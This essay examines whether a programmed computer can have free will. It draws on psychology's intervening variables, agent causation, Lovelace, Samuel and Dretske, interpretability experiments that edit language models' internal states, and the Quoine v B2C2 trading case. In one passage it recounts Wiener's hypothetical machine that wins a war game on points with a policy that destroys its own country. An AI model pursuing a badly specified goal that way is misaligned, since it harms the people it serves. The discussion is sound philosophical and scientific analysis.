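# Free will, intervening variables and the claim that a computer only does what it is programmed to do

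## The objection and the terms it is stated in

Free will is the capacity to choose between courses of action and to control which one follows. People ordinarily credit one another with it. The philosopher Christian List (2025) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a judge attributes a planned crime to the offender's free will, but not harm caused by a sleepwalker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) treats "free will" as a term of art for some sort of capacity of rational agents to choose among alternatives, but philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about which sort.

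The disagreement later extended to computers. Many people hold that a machine cannot choose. They argue that nothing like a will intervenes between its input and its output, so it only does what someone programmed it to do. On this view, anyone with the program could work out the machine's behaviour in advance, and nothing it does is a real moral choice. In a 1951 broadcast, the mathematician Alan Turing said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, while a programmed computer has no latitude in what it does, and that these two facts "must somehow be reconciled". Proudfoot, who has traced the question through Turing's papers on machine intelligence, notes that Turing never committed himself on whether people have free will and allowed that the feeling of having it might be an illusion.

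### The argument in steps

Call what reaches a person or machine from outside the stimulus, and what it then does the response. The objection then runs as follows.

1. A free choice needs something between stimulus and response that the two do not settle.
2. In a computer, the program settles everything between them.
3. So anyone who knows the program and the input can predict the computer's behaviour.
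4. A moral choice must be free.
5. So a programmed system makes no moral choices.

The conclusion, (5), rests on (1), (2) and (4). The claim about prediction, (3), is a by-product that the argument doesn't need. It is probably included because people tend to treat predictability as the visible sign that nothing free is going on inside.

In step (1), the objector wants something that nothing fixed beforehand determines, whether outside the machine or inside it. A program is not enough for him, although it does come between stimulus and response, where psychologists place intervening variables such as hunger. Two computers with different programs respond differently to the same keystrokes, and the keystrokes don't determine what the program is. If the objector counted that as enough, he would have no objection left.

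A popular form of the idea appears in a passage of *The Courage to Create* reproduced by the Rollo May Consortium. The psychologist Rollo May wrote there in 1975 that human freedom involves "our capacity to pause between the stimulus and response" and to choose which response to throw one's weight behind. A better-known saying about a "space" between the two is attributed to the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. According to the Viktor Frankl Institute's *Alleged quote*, it reached the public through the author Stephen Covey, who said he had found it in a library book and had not noted the author or title. Neither version explains what happens during the pause. A computer also does a good deal between input and output, so the objector has to add that what the computer does there could not have gone any other way.

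Step (4) draws support from how philosophers define free will. Levy (2024) reports in *Free Will* that they typically understand it as the kind and degree of control people need over their actions to deserve blame or praise for them. By that definition, a choice for which someone deserves blame is a free choice. But "moral choice" can also mean a choice that is right or wrong, whether or not it makes sense to blame whoever made it. The definition doesn't support (4) if "moral choice" has this weaker sense.

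### The terms, with a case for each

A **program** is the set of written instructions that determine what a computer does in each state with each input. In a car park ticket machine, for example, the state is the amount paid so far and the input is the next coin. For each combination of the two, the program specifies a step, such as showing the amount still due, printing a ticket or giving change.

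A system is **deterministic** if its present state and input allow only one next state. When someone enters seven times eight on a working pocket calculator with a cleared display, it can only give 56.

Behaviour is **predictable** if some observer can work it out before it happens, so predictability depends on the observer as well as on the thing observed. If a phone shuffles songs by applying a fixed rule to a starting number, the order is deterministic. The listener still doesn't know what comes next, but an engineer who had the rule and the number could write out the whole list.

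Lumen Learning's open textbook chapter *Freedom of the Will* illustrates **free will** with the case of Quinn, a student who can stay at home and study the night before an exam or go out with friends. The choice seems to be hers. She goes out, and when she arrives exhausted the next morning, she blames herself because she thinks she could and should have studied. The chapter then raises the doubt central to the debate, that her night out may have been the inevitable result of what came before it.

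Quinn's self-reproach depends on her having had **alternative possibilities**, meaning that she could have done something else. Some accounts of freedom do not require this. Open Education Alberta's *Existence of Free Will* distinguishes "easy freedom", the ability to do what you want, from the freedom of forking paths. If Anya wants a sip of coffee and takes one, she has the easy kind. On the forking-paths view, she sipped freely only if she could also have left the cup alone.

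The **source condition** requires an action to originate in the agent, and not in someone or something that made the agent that way. For example, a small boy tells his sister he is sorry, in words his father dictated a minute earlier. He could have refused, so he had an alternative, but most people would say the apology was really the father's. A stricter version of the condition extends to upbringing. If the father had spent years raising a son who apologises readily, one could ask whether that son's apologies were also really the father's.

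Both conditions can be defined so strictly that no human could meet them. List gives two examples: the ability to make choices that overrule the laws of nature, and control over everything that ever shaped one's personality, preferences and beliefs. Courts require neither when they hold someone to a contract. If the objector sets the standard that high, both the machine and the programmer fail to meet it.

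### The positions on free will, and who holds them

The philosophical positions differ over causal determinism, which Levy defines as the thesis that prior events completely cause all events. Whether the thesis is true is a question for physics, and philosophers mostly argue about what would follow for free will if it were true.

**Compatibilism** is the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine every choice. Compatibilists typically judge whether a choice was free by how it came about, for instance whether it responded to the person's own reasons or resulted from a compulsion. Some deny that free will requires the ability to have done otherwise, while others accept this requirement but explain the ability in a way that is compatible with determinism.

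**Libertarianism** about free will, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, combines two claims. The first, called incompatibilism, is that a choice determined by earlier causes is not free. The second is that people do choose freely, so earlier causes do not determine some choices.

**Free-will scepticism** is the view that nobody has the free will required for blame and praise in the full sense. The sceptics List describes think that people have no more control over their apparently free choices than over their reflexes, because everything people do follows from a physical system evolving under the laws of nature.

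The best figures on how philosophers divide over free will come from an online survey that Bourget and Chalmers ran in October and November 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). No later edition seems to have followed. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the 2020 survey. PhilPapers' *Free will* (2020), the page for this question, gives 1,758 respondents and also compares a narrower set of departments with similar ones in a 2009 survey.

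| Accept or lean towards | All respondents, 2020 | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |

Another 11.4% gave a different answer, including 4.6% who were undecided and 2.5% who found the question too unclear. The shares for all respondents add up to 100.6% because respondents could endorse more than one view.

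Compatibilists form a clear majority, and their share in the comparable departments grew slightly over the eleven years. I would not rely heavily on that here.

Bourget and Chalmers do not offer their figures as a guide to which view is true, and they did not mention machines in the question. A philosopher can be a compatibilist about people and still think that no computer has the capacities that make a determined choice free.

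### Which step each position denies

Compatibilists deny (1), at least on the strong reading the objector needs. If a choice can be free even though earlier causes settled it, then (2) could be true of a computer and the computer might still be free. Compatibilists must still say what a free chooser needs instead, and check whether the computer has it. List keeps alternative possibilities in his definition of free will and in effect disputes (2). On his view, a system whose circuits allow only one outcome may still have several courses of action open to it when described as an agent.

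Libertarians accept (1), and those who also accept (2) and (4) reach (5). The objection in its usual form applies a libertarian argument about people to machines. To reject (5) while keeping (1), a libertarian would have to find a machine for which (2) is false, or give up (4).

Free-will sceptics can accept every step of the argument, but they reject the claim that usually accompanies it, that people can make free choices and machines cannot. If moral choices must be free, the sceptic has to conclude that people make no moral choices either. A sceptic who cannot accept that conclusion has to reject (4).

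Others drop (4) without being sceptics. List cites a 2004 paper in which Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. Some contest (2) on factual grounds, since nobody writes out a large language model's behaviour as rules; developers train the model by automatically adjusting its numerical weights using data. The contrary view, that a machine only carries out orders, goes back at least to Ada Lovelace in 1843. Turing replied to (3) that machines often took him by surprise.

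### Three complaints in one

Someone who says that a computer "only does what it is programmed to do" may be making any of three complaints: that it could not have done otherwise, that what it did originated in the programmer and not in it, or that someone could have foreseen what it did. All three seem true of the ticket machine, which may be why they are easy to confuse. Philosophers separate at least the first two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a consequence argument and an origination argument separately among the arguments for incompatibilism. The consequence argument is roughly that, under determinism, our actions follow from the distant past and the laws of nature, neither of which is up to us, so we cannot do otherwise. The origination argument is that, under determinism, the chain of causes behind an action starts outside the person. Proudfoot finds both worries in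 Geoffrey Jefferson, a critic of thinking machines who complained in 1949 that the operator arranges the machine's method in advance and demanded that a machine find its own words.

Turing described a machine whose behaviour is determined but that an observer may be unable to predict. It makes its choices by reading off the digits of π. Those digits never vary, so the machine could not have chosen otherwise, but its behaviour looks random to an observer who does not know how it works.

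If a truly random roulette wheel replaces the digits, nobody can foresee what the machine will do, and it could have done something else. Yet Proudfoot argues that this gives it no freedom in any intuitive sense. The machine never chooses; it could have behaved differently only because the wheel might have stopped elsewhere, and its behaviour originates in the machine only because the wheel is one of its parts.

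People supply cases of the opposite kind. List does not like alcohol and orders a non-alcoholic drink every time he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict the order, but he maintains that it is still up to him, because they predict it by knowing his reasons and he could order something else. The boy with the dictated apology also had an alternative, but the complaint that his words came from someone else remains.

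Martin Luther is the hardest case to classify. He reportedly refused to renounce his criticism of the Church with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other". The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that Luther could not have acted otherwise, but holds that the act was still free because Luther was its author. If that is right, an action can meet the source condition without alternative possibilities. List, however, thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which Luther was not prepared to do.

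## What stands between stimulus and response in people and in machines

List and Dennett disagree about whether Luther could have recanted, but both explain his refusal by something about Luther. A monk with weaker convictions might have given way to the same demand. Experimental psychologists similarly found that the stimulus alone did not explain what a rat did, so they had to include something about the rat in the explanation.

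### Hunger at a choice point

The American psychologist Edward Tolman did much to make such explanations respectable. Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits him as the first to recognise that understanding animal behaviour requires making the concepts of purpose and knowledge testable by experiment. Tolman set out his scheme most systematically in a 1938 paper, *The Determiners of Behavior at a Choice Point*. UTEP's *Edward Tolman* defines a choice point as a place in a maze where a rat can go left or right.

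Suppose food always lies on the left in a maze. A trained rat that has not eaten for a day turns left almost every time, while an equally well-trained rat that has just eaten its fill turns either way. The maze is the same for both, so there must be a difference in the rats themselves, which we would naturally call hunger.

Tolman could in principle have written the rat's behaviour as one enormous function of everything the experimenter controls, including the feeding schedule and the kind of food. He thought that working through every combination would be a "humanly endless task". So he divided the function into parts, with hunger and similar terms in the middle, and called these terms intervening variables. With *v* for the intervening variable, the scheme comes to two formulas:

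response = f(stimulus, *v*)

*v* = g(history, constitution)

History is what has happened to the animal so far, including its last meal, and constitution is how it is built. The function g gives the animal's state, *v*, and f gives its response to a particular stimulus in that state. The same stimulus can bring different responses because *v* can differ.

Neal Miller, another American psychologist, argued in 1959 that an intervening variable can reduce the number of laws a psychologist needs. Suppose she can make a rat thirsty in three ways, by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting salt solution, and has three measures of the result, such as how much the rat drinks. Connecting each cause directly to each measure takes nine laws, but with thirst in between she needs only six, three linking the causes to thirst and three linking thirst to the measures. The shorter scheme is also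 riskier, because if one variable lies behind all three measures, they should rise and fall together, and they may not.

### Whether the middle term is needed

The two formulas also show how to get rid of *v*. Substituting the second into the first gives

response = f(stimulus, g(history, constitution))

and *v* no longer appears. Anyone who knows that a trained rat has gone a day without food can predict the left turn and never use the word "hunger".

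B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, objected to explaining behaviour by inner states in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). He described a chain with three links: someone deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. Skinner accepted that inner states exist, but argued that thirst doesn't help anyone control drinking until they know what causes it, and that they can then relate the drinking directly to the deprivation. He added that the middle link can be skipped only if each link determines the next, a condition that matters for free will.

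In *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) asked what kind of thing a theory places between stimulus and response. They used Clark Hull's learning theory, in which "habit strength" is a product of factors that depend on four measured quantities, including the number of rewards and the delay before each. By grouping the factors differently, they could define 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables. Every set gives the same predictions, so psychologists can judge such a variable only by whether it is convenient.

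When an engineer states the resistance of a wire, she says only how much current a given voltage will drive through it, and her statement is true if the measurements agree. An electron, however, is supposed to be a thing, so a theory about electrons could be false even if every measurement came out as predicted. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed to keep "intervening variable" for terms like resistance and to call terms like electron **hypothetical constructs**. Hunger is an intervening variable in this sense if it is shorthand for the effect of the hours since the last full meal. If a psychologist means a condition of the rat's blood and brain, she is using a hypothetical construct, and physiologists might find that the rat has no such condition. MacCorquodale and Meehl would also have accepted a broader usage that calls both kinds intervening variables, which is more convenient here.

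They warned that a term can shift from one kind to the other without anyone noticing. A psychoanalyst may introduce libido as a general name for sexual needs, and a few pages later describe it as flowing, building up behind a dam and turning into anxiety, although the nervous system has no pipes for it to flow through. The word "will" can shift in the same way. It can begin as a name for the fact that people in the same situation act differently, and end as a name for an inner thing that computers seem obviously to lack. The contrast between real inner causes and "useful fictions" is older than behaviourism, and *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* connects it with Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger.

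The philosopher of science Carl Hempel stated Skinner's complaint in its most general form in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). Scientists try to connect their observations by introducing terms for things they don't observe. If the terms don't connect the observations, they are unnecessary. If they do, a law linking the observations directly would work as well, so the terms are still unnecessary. Hempel rejected this conclusion because it depends on the assumption that theories are useful only for deducing one observation from another. He replied that theoretical terms also make theories simpler and support inferences to conclusions that are only probable.

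### A turnstile and a robot

The psychologists' scheme fits machines without adjustment. A coin-operated turnstile has two states and accepts two inputs.

| State | Input | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Push | Arm stays shut | Locked |
| Locked | Coin | Bolt draws back | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | Push | Arm turns and one person passes | Locked |
| Unlocked | Coin | Machine keeps the coin | Unlocked |

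A turnstile responds differently to the same push depending on whether a coin came first. The intervening variable *v* is its state, locked or unlocked. Its history is the coins and pushes so far, and its constitution is the mechanism; a turnstile built to require two coins would stay locked after one. So machines do have intervening variables in the psychologists' sense.

Skinner's shortcut works here too, since a visitor who has never seen inside the machine can learn that the arm turns if the last input was a coin and stays shut if it was a push. Knowing about the bolt inside has the kind of extra use Hempel had in mind, because it lets the visitor guess that rust will jam the bolt, which they couldn't guess from any record of coins and pushes.

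A manufacturer could replace the bolt with a magnet and a memory chip, and the table would still be correct. *Robots* (Putnam, 1964) makes the corresponding point about minds. When psychologists state a theory, they attribute states to an organism and specify only how those states relate to one another, to stimuli and to responses, not what they are made of. Putnam credits Jerry Fodor with observing that physically different structures can therefore obey the same psychological theory. He concludes that a robot and a human being may exhibit "repression" in exactly the same sense.

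Putnam also saw that psychological states are harder to replace one at a time than the state of a turnstile. Someone will answer a question correctly only if she both knows the answer and wants to answer correctly, so neither state has its own piece of behaviour that could stand in for it. Putnam argued that a robot can have internal states related in this way. He treated whether such a robot would be conscious as a further question, and he separately answered an objection about programmed robots.

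### Changing the variable inside a language model

A mechanic can check that a turnstile's "unlocked" state is more than shorthand for "a coin came last". Without inserting a coin, she opens the case, draws the bolt back by hand and pushes the arm. A law that mentions only coins and pushes predicts that the arm will stay shut, but it turns. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained models, run the same kind of check on large language models. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), such interventions are among the most direct ways to find out whether an internal feature influences a model's output or merely accompanies it.

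A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers, and the last layer yields a prediction of the next piece of text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied those lists in models made by Anthropic, the company they work for. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which change to the numbers makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand sample texts, to produce that word now or later. They could then see which words were active inside the model at a given layer, and exchange one word for another without otherwise changing the numbers.

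One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" was active in the model's middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed to 6.

They repeated the exchange on 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They then considered another explanation, that the numbers for "spider" already contain some of the answer "8". If so, exchanging the animals and exchanging the answers should take effect at the same depth in the network. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model works out the animal first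 and uses it to get the number.

Another of their experiments looks much more like the turnstile. The researchers gave the model a list of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad. They then told it to consider whether to repeat or switch, and to reply with a single letter. The reported outcome corresponds to the coin, and the request for a letter to the push. After the "happy" report, words such as "repeat" were active inside the model and it chose A; after the "sad" report, "switch" was active and it chose B. When the researchers swapped these words between the two cases, both choices flipped. They present this as a worked example, not a measured success rate, so the 50 prompts are better evidence that the method works in general.

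An active word does not always affect the response. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the active word "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been active in all three tasks, but only the first two responses depended on it.

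A changed output does not prove that anyone has changed a variable the model uses, because an edit can also force the output directly. To separate the two cases, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to track a state through a series of moves. The order of the moves mattered, as it does when someone turns and flips a square card. The researchers reversed a two-valued part of the state inside the model and left the model's written notes unchanged. If the model computes from that value, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, against about 2% after similar edits elsewhere. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so they had not simply planted an answer.

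The same team then examined a popular way of steering models, which adds an averaged direction to the model's internal numbers. This changed the outputs, but in the two cases they tested, the added direction was 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change. When it was scaled down to natural size, it had little effect.

Researchers can read some internal signals but can't use them to control behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of a model's internal state predicted fairly well how settled its upcoming action was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet pushing the state in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. The experimenters altered only certain layers and directions, so changing others might have worked.

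So language models have intervening variables in MacCorquodale and Meehl's stronger sense, at least for some tasks. The variable is a real state inside the machine, and changing it changes the response to the same prompt. The results are much less informative about freedom. The prompt and the trained weights made "repeat" active before the edit, and the researchers then made "switch" active. Nothing in the experiment suggested that the model could have gone the other way at either point with its internal state unchanged. The findings bear on List's requirement that an agent's intentions cause its actions, but a libertarian about free will requires more than that. The findings also do not settle whether the model experiences anything, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* points out in its discussion of Gurnee and colleagues' work.

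### What the objector has to add

The objector can accept the examples of the turnstile, Putnam's robot and the edited language model, because he requires more than a *v* between stimulus and response. But he has to say whether history and constitution determine the *v* he has in mind.

Suppose they do. Then g fixes *v*, and a machine can have such a variable, because machines have histories and constitutions too. The objector could answer that only a living constitution counts, perhaps because only living things feel hunger or care about anything. That may be true, but it is a different objection, about what machines are made of or whether they feel. He can no longer complain that something settles the machine's choice in advance, since on this supposition something settles the human's too.

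Suppose instead that a person's history and constitution do not fully determine the response. Two people could then be alike in everything that has happened to them and in every detail of their bodies, hear the same demand, and respond differently. Skinner had to rule out this possibility for his shortcut to work, and the objector has to explain what makes the difference. Chance is one candidate, but the machine with the roulette wheel had that too and seemed no freer for it. The traditional libertarian answer is that the agent makes the difference.

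### The agent as cause

Most explanations of behaviour trace each event to an earlier one, as when a smell reaches the rat, a nerve fires and a leg moves. Defenders of **agent causation** hold that in a free action the person causes the decision, and that no earlier event makes the person do so. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century. Roderick Chisholm revived it in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964), where he wrote that each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved".

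Later versions of this account give reasons a role in the decision. When Quinn, the student, went out the night before her exam, the exam had inclined her to stay at home and the invitation to go. Her reasons may have made going out more likely, perhaps by seven to three, but Quinn, not her reasons, settled whether she went. In *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* (2003), Randolph Clarke worked out a version in which the reasons and the agent together cause the decision. On such an account, her choice is intelligible, because she acted on reasons she had, and it is more than luck, because she controlled which reasons prevailed.

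An agent causationist would also reject the demand to write the missing part into the formula. If the missing part were a variable, one could ask what set its value. Quinn is a person, not a quantity, so the question of what set her value has no answer. Critics may call that an evasion, but it follows from the view, because if another variable could express her contribution, her decision would again be the output of a function.

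C. D. Broad raised the best-known difficulty in 1934. A decision happens at a particular time, and an explanation of it should account for why it happened then. Quinn existed all afternoon, so her existence cannot explain why she decided at eight o'clock. Defenders reply that she had the power all along but could use it only once the invitation had come and she was weighing it up. That explains why she didn't decide before eight, but not why she went out instead of staying at home. Defenders say that no further explanation of that choice exists or is needed. Clarke himself came to doubt, on balance, that a person could be a cause in the required sense.

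A different difficulty matters more for the comparison with machines. Imagine a second student with the same reasons, in whom chance alone settles the matter, again at odds of seven to three. Over many evenings both students would go out about equally often, and no record of their behaviour would show which of them had the special power. Defenders of the power usually appeal to the sense, while acting, that the decision is up to oneself. That sense may give a person some evidence about her own case, but it gives her none about whether a machine has the power.

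The agent causationist still has a good argument against an ordinary computer. Its circuits are deterministic, so they leave nothing for an agent to determine. But the argument does not extend to every possible machine. Timothy O'Connor, who defended agent causation in *Persons and Causes* (2000), holds that the power of agent causation emerges in physical beings when they are organised the right way. If he is right, anyone who wants to rule out all machines has to say which kind of organisation produces that power and why nobody could build it.

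## The case that a machine only carries out its program

Objectors who say that a machine only carries out its program argue that whatever looks like the machine's own contribution came from the people who wrote the program. Their argument does not rely on the power that agent causationists attribute to people, which no record of behaviour could reveal. The objectors differ over whether the programmers supplied the method, the intentions or the reasons behind what the machine does.

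### Who supplies the method

Lovelace gave the best-known early version of this claim in *Notes by the Translator* in 1843. She was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Punched cards, an idea borrowed from the Jacquard loom, would determine which operations it performed. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

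Lovelace made the remark, which sounds dismissive on its own, while warning readers that people tend to overrate a new invention and then undervalue it once it disappoints them. Elsewhere in the notes she expected a good deal of the engine. It might compose elaborate music of any length if someone could express the relations between musical notes as rules. It could also produce numbers that nobody had reliably worked out. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for disturbances in the moon's motion, but their results agreed exactly on only 101. Lovelace thought the engine would remove such errors of calculation.

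She even described something resembling a choice in her procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many branches of mathematics. One operation gives either zero or a positive number, and the engine follows one of two courses depending on the result. Whoever prepared the cards would have specified both courses and the condition for taking each.

So Lovelace meant that people have to discover the rules, and the engine then works out what follows from them. She cannot have meant that the engine would never produce anything new. Turing's reply that machines often took him by surprise does not refute her claim, because the consequences of a mathematician's own rules can surprise her too. A better reply is that a child doing long division also follows a method that a teacher supplied, but we still say that the child worked out the answer.

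The physicist Douglas Hartree wrote in 1949, in a passage that Proudfoot quotes, that the designer and operator of a calculating machine do all the thinking beforehand, and that the machine can only follow their instructions exactly. A child who understands division may notice that an answer is absurd and go back over the working, but Hartree's machine would print the answer unless someone had thought to include a check. Hartree was talking about the machines of his day, however. In 1950 Turing quoted him as allowing that engineers might one day build equipment that could learn, and as calling the question exciting.

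Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon in Manchester, asked for more in his Lister Oration of the same year. He complained that a machine answers only the problems someone gives it. To satisfy him, Proudfoot reports, it would have to create concepts and add to knowledge as well as find its own words. He thought reflexes and determinism could explain much about the nervous system but left a "fringe" in which free will might act. His most famous demand was that a machine write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, so if a poet had put the thoughts into the program, Jefferson would have credited the poet with the sonnet, however good it was.

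### Whose intentions

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Science* in May 1960 that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, which makes them both effective and dangerous. He worried that a fast machine, even one that never turned against anyone, might finish acting before people understood what it was doing. He concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. He imagined a machine that learns to win a war game. If the rules for winning don't match what the country wants, the machine could win on points with a policy that destroys the country.

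Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts program had learned to beat him, published a reply in September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer specified. For example, a route planner whose programmer wants drivers to arrive quickly might send a driver through a village to avoid an accident. Nobody had that detour in mind, but it follows from the programmer's aim and the traffic data.

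Samuel did not see learning as a problem for his argument. A program might change the rules by which it derives its subsidiary intentions, or change how it changes those rules, but only after someone had told it how. He saw a complete gap between carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and having a will.

Samuel's argument is stronger than Hartree's, because it doesn't require anyone to have thought of each step beforehand. But the fact that an intention derives from another person's doesn't by itself show that it belongs to that person. Suppose a general orders a sergeant to hold a bridge, and the sergeant decides to put two soldiers on the north bank. He derives this decision from the general's order by methods the army taught him, but it is still his. Samuel would presumably answer that the sergeant has a will and could have refused. That is true, but the answer assumes the difference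 between people and machines that the argument was meant to establish. Samuel more or less acknowledged this when he wrote that anyone who rejected his conclusion must believe either in magic or that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He refused to believe the latter.

He also failed to answer Wiener's main worry. The war-game machine could get all its intentions from people and still do what Wiener feared if those people had described victory badly.

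Samuel allowed one possible exception, the networks of artificial nerve cells that engineers were then proposing to train without knowing the internal connections. The largest they could build was closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, so he saw no immediate threat. If such machines became practical, he wrote, people would have to examine them much more closely than he or Wiener had.

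The philosopher Mortimer Adler included a similar exception in his definition. In *The Challenge to the Computer* (2008), a reissue of a 1960s text, he states the objection in almost its popular form: "The programmed computer does only what it is programmed to do." He then turns from such computers to what he calls robots. A robot starts with a few fixed connections, like those an infant is born with, and learns the rest from experience and teaching. Adler also expects it to make mistakes that no mechanical defect fully explains.

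A robot that could converse would have threatened Adler's position more than that of most objectors, because he had argued that conceptual thought requires something immaterial and took ordinary conversation as sufficient evidence of such thought. He wrote that if a robot learned English and could converse as people do, its success would refute his argument, and he would have to look for the error. He dismissed as fanciful the idea that an immaterial ingredient might have entered the machine unnoticed.

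### Whose reasons

Jefferson's "because" remained undeveloped until the philosopher Fred Dretske took it up in *Machines and the Mental* (1985) and *Can Intelligence Be Artificial?* (1993). Dretske accepted that machines contain states that stand for things in the world, but asked whether what a state stands for ever explains what the machine does.

1. A metal strip in the thermostat bends as the room cools. The bend indicates the temperature, and the designer gave it that job.
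2. At 18 degrees the strip touches a contact and the boiler starts. The shape of the strip explains why the boiler starts at that moment.
3. The strip starts the boiler, and not the doorbell, because an engineer connected it to the boiler. She did so because she knew that the strip bends in the cold.
4. So the fact that the bend indicates cold helps to explain the connection only through what the engineer knew.
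5. A system acts for reasons of its own only if what its inner states indicate explains why they have their effects, without passing through a designer's knowledge.
6. So the thermostat does not start the boiler for a reason of its own.

The engineer connected the strip to the boiler because of what she believed about it, whether or not she was right. If she had picked up the wrong strip, one that bends in damp air, she would still have connected it, and it would start the boiler whenever it touched the contact.

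The same reasoning applies to a program. A programmer writes an email filter that marks any message containing the word "lottery" and moves marked messages to a junk folder. He made the filter move marked messages because, to him, the mark means "probably junk". But the mark would still cause the computer to move the message if it meant nothing.

Dretske's argument is also compatible with the evidence that machines have real intervening variables. If someone bends the thermostat's strip by hand in a warm room, the boiler starts, just as the turnstile's arm turns after a mechanic draws back the bolt. So the strip is an inner cause of the response. Dretske can accept this and still deny that the strip's meaning explains anything the thermostat does.

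In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske identified learning as the missing ingredient. Suppose a rat gets food only if it presses a lever while a tone is sounding. Some state of its brain indicates the tone. After enough trials, that state makes the rat press, and it came to do so because it indicated the tone. No engineer had to know about the state or connect it to anything. What the state indicates therefore explains the rat's own behaviour.

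Drawing the line at learning has awkward results. Some moths dive when they hear a bat, and natural selection, not the moth's own experience, connected the hearing to the dive. Dretske accepted that such a moth does not dive because of what its inner state means. The same is presumably true of human reflexes. Daniel Dennett objected that if the connection is the right one, it should not matter whether learning, evolution or a far-sighted engineer made it. His objection is harder to resist when machines can be copied. If one machine learns to sort parcels and a technician copies its settings into an identical machine, the two will sort alike. Dretske has to say that only the first has reasons of its own, at least until the copy has learned something for itself.

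### A court looks for a mind

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what follows in practice if a program only does what it is programmed to do. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely by himself. The program set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders to set a price, Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate at the time of the dispute was about 0.04 bitcoin.

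On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's own orders to match. That program stopped creating new orders, and over the next six days the existing ones ran down. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was by then Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

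Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, one party's mistake can undo a contract if the other party knew of it, or should have known of it and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were taking place.

The trial judge therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted. In *2019 SGHCI 3* (2019) he held that the programs were deterministic, had no mind of their own and "do and only do what they have been programmed to do". He compared them to a kitchen blender, where a court interested in intention would ask the cook who filled it and switched it on. Whoever switches on trading software may know little about what it will do, so the judge looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the relevant part. Boonen knew that his program would offer ether at the fallback price if the orders ran out, and thought it unlikely that anyone would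 accept. The judge found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and not in the belief that only a mistaken trader would pay it, and he upheld the contracts.

Four of the five appeal judges agreed. They added that knowledge gained between the programming and the contract also counts, because someone might discover a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it. Two academic commentators had complained that the trial judge's approach required a programmer to foresee future mistakes. The majority replied that he need not foresee the particular accident, and that it would be enough if he had designed the program to exploit that type of mistake.

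The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, also accepted that the programs had worked mechanically, but unlike the other four, he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. Since no one could have known of the mistake as it happened, he asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades. The answer was in an email Boonen sent the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

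All five judges accepted the objectors' premise that a machine only carries out its program, but this did not settle whose mind to examine or at what moment, or establish that anyone had intended the result. Boonen had chosen a price and a condition for using it, and the program carried out his choice exactly. The majority nevertheless said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm" to know of the customers' mistake. Every instruction came from a person, as Samuel said, but Wiener was right that this would not keep the outcome close to what anyone wanted.

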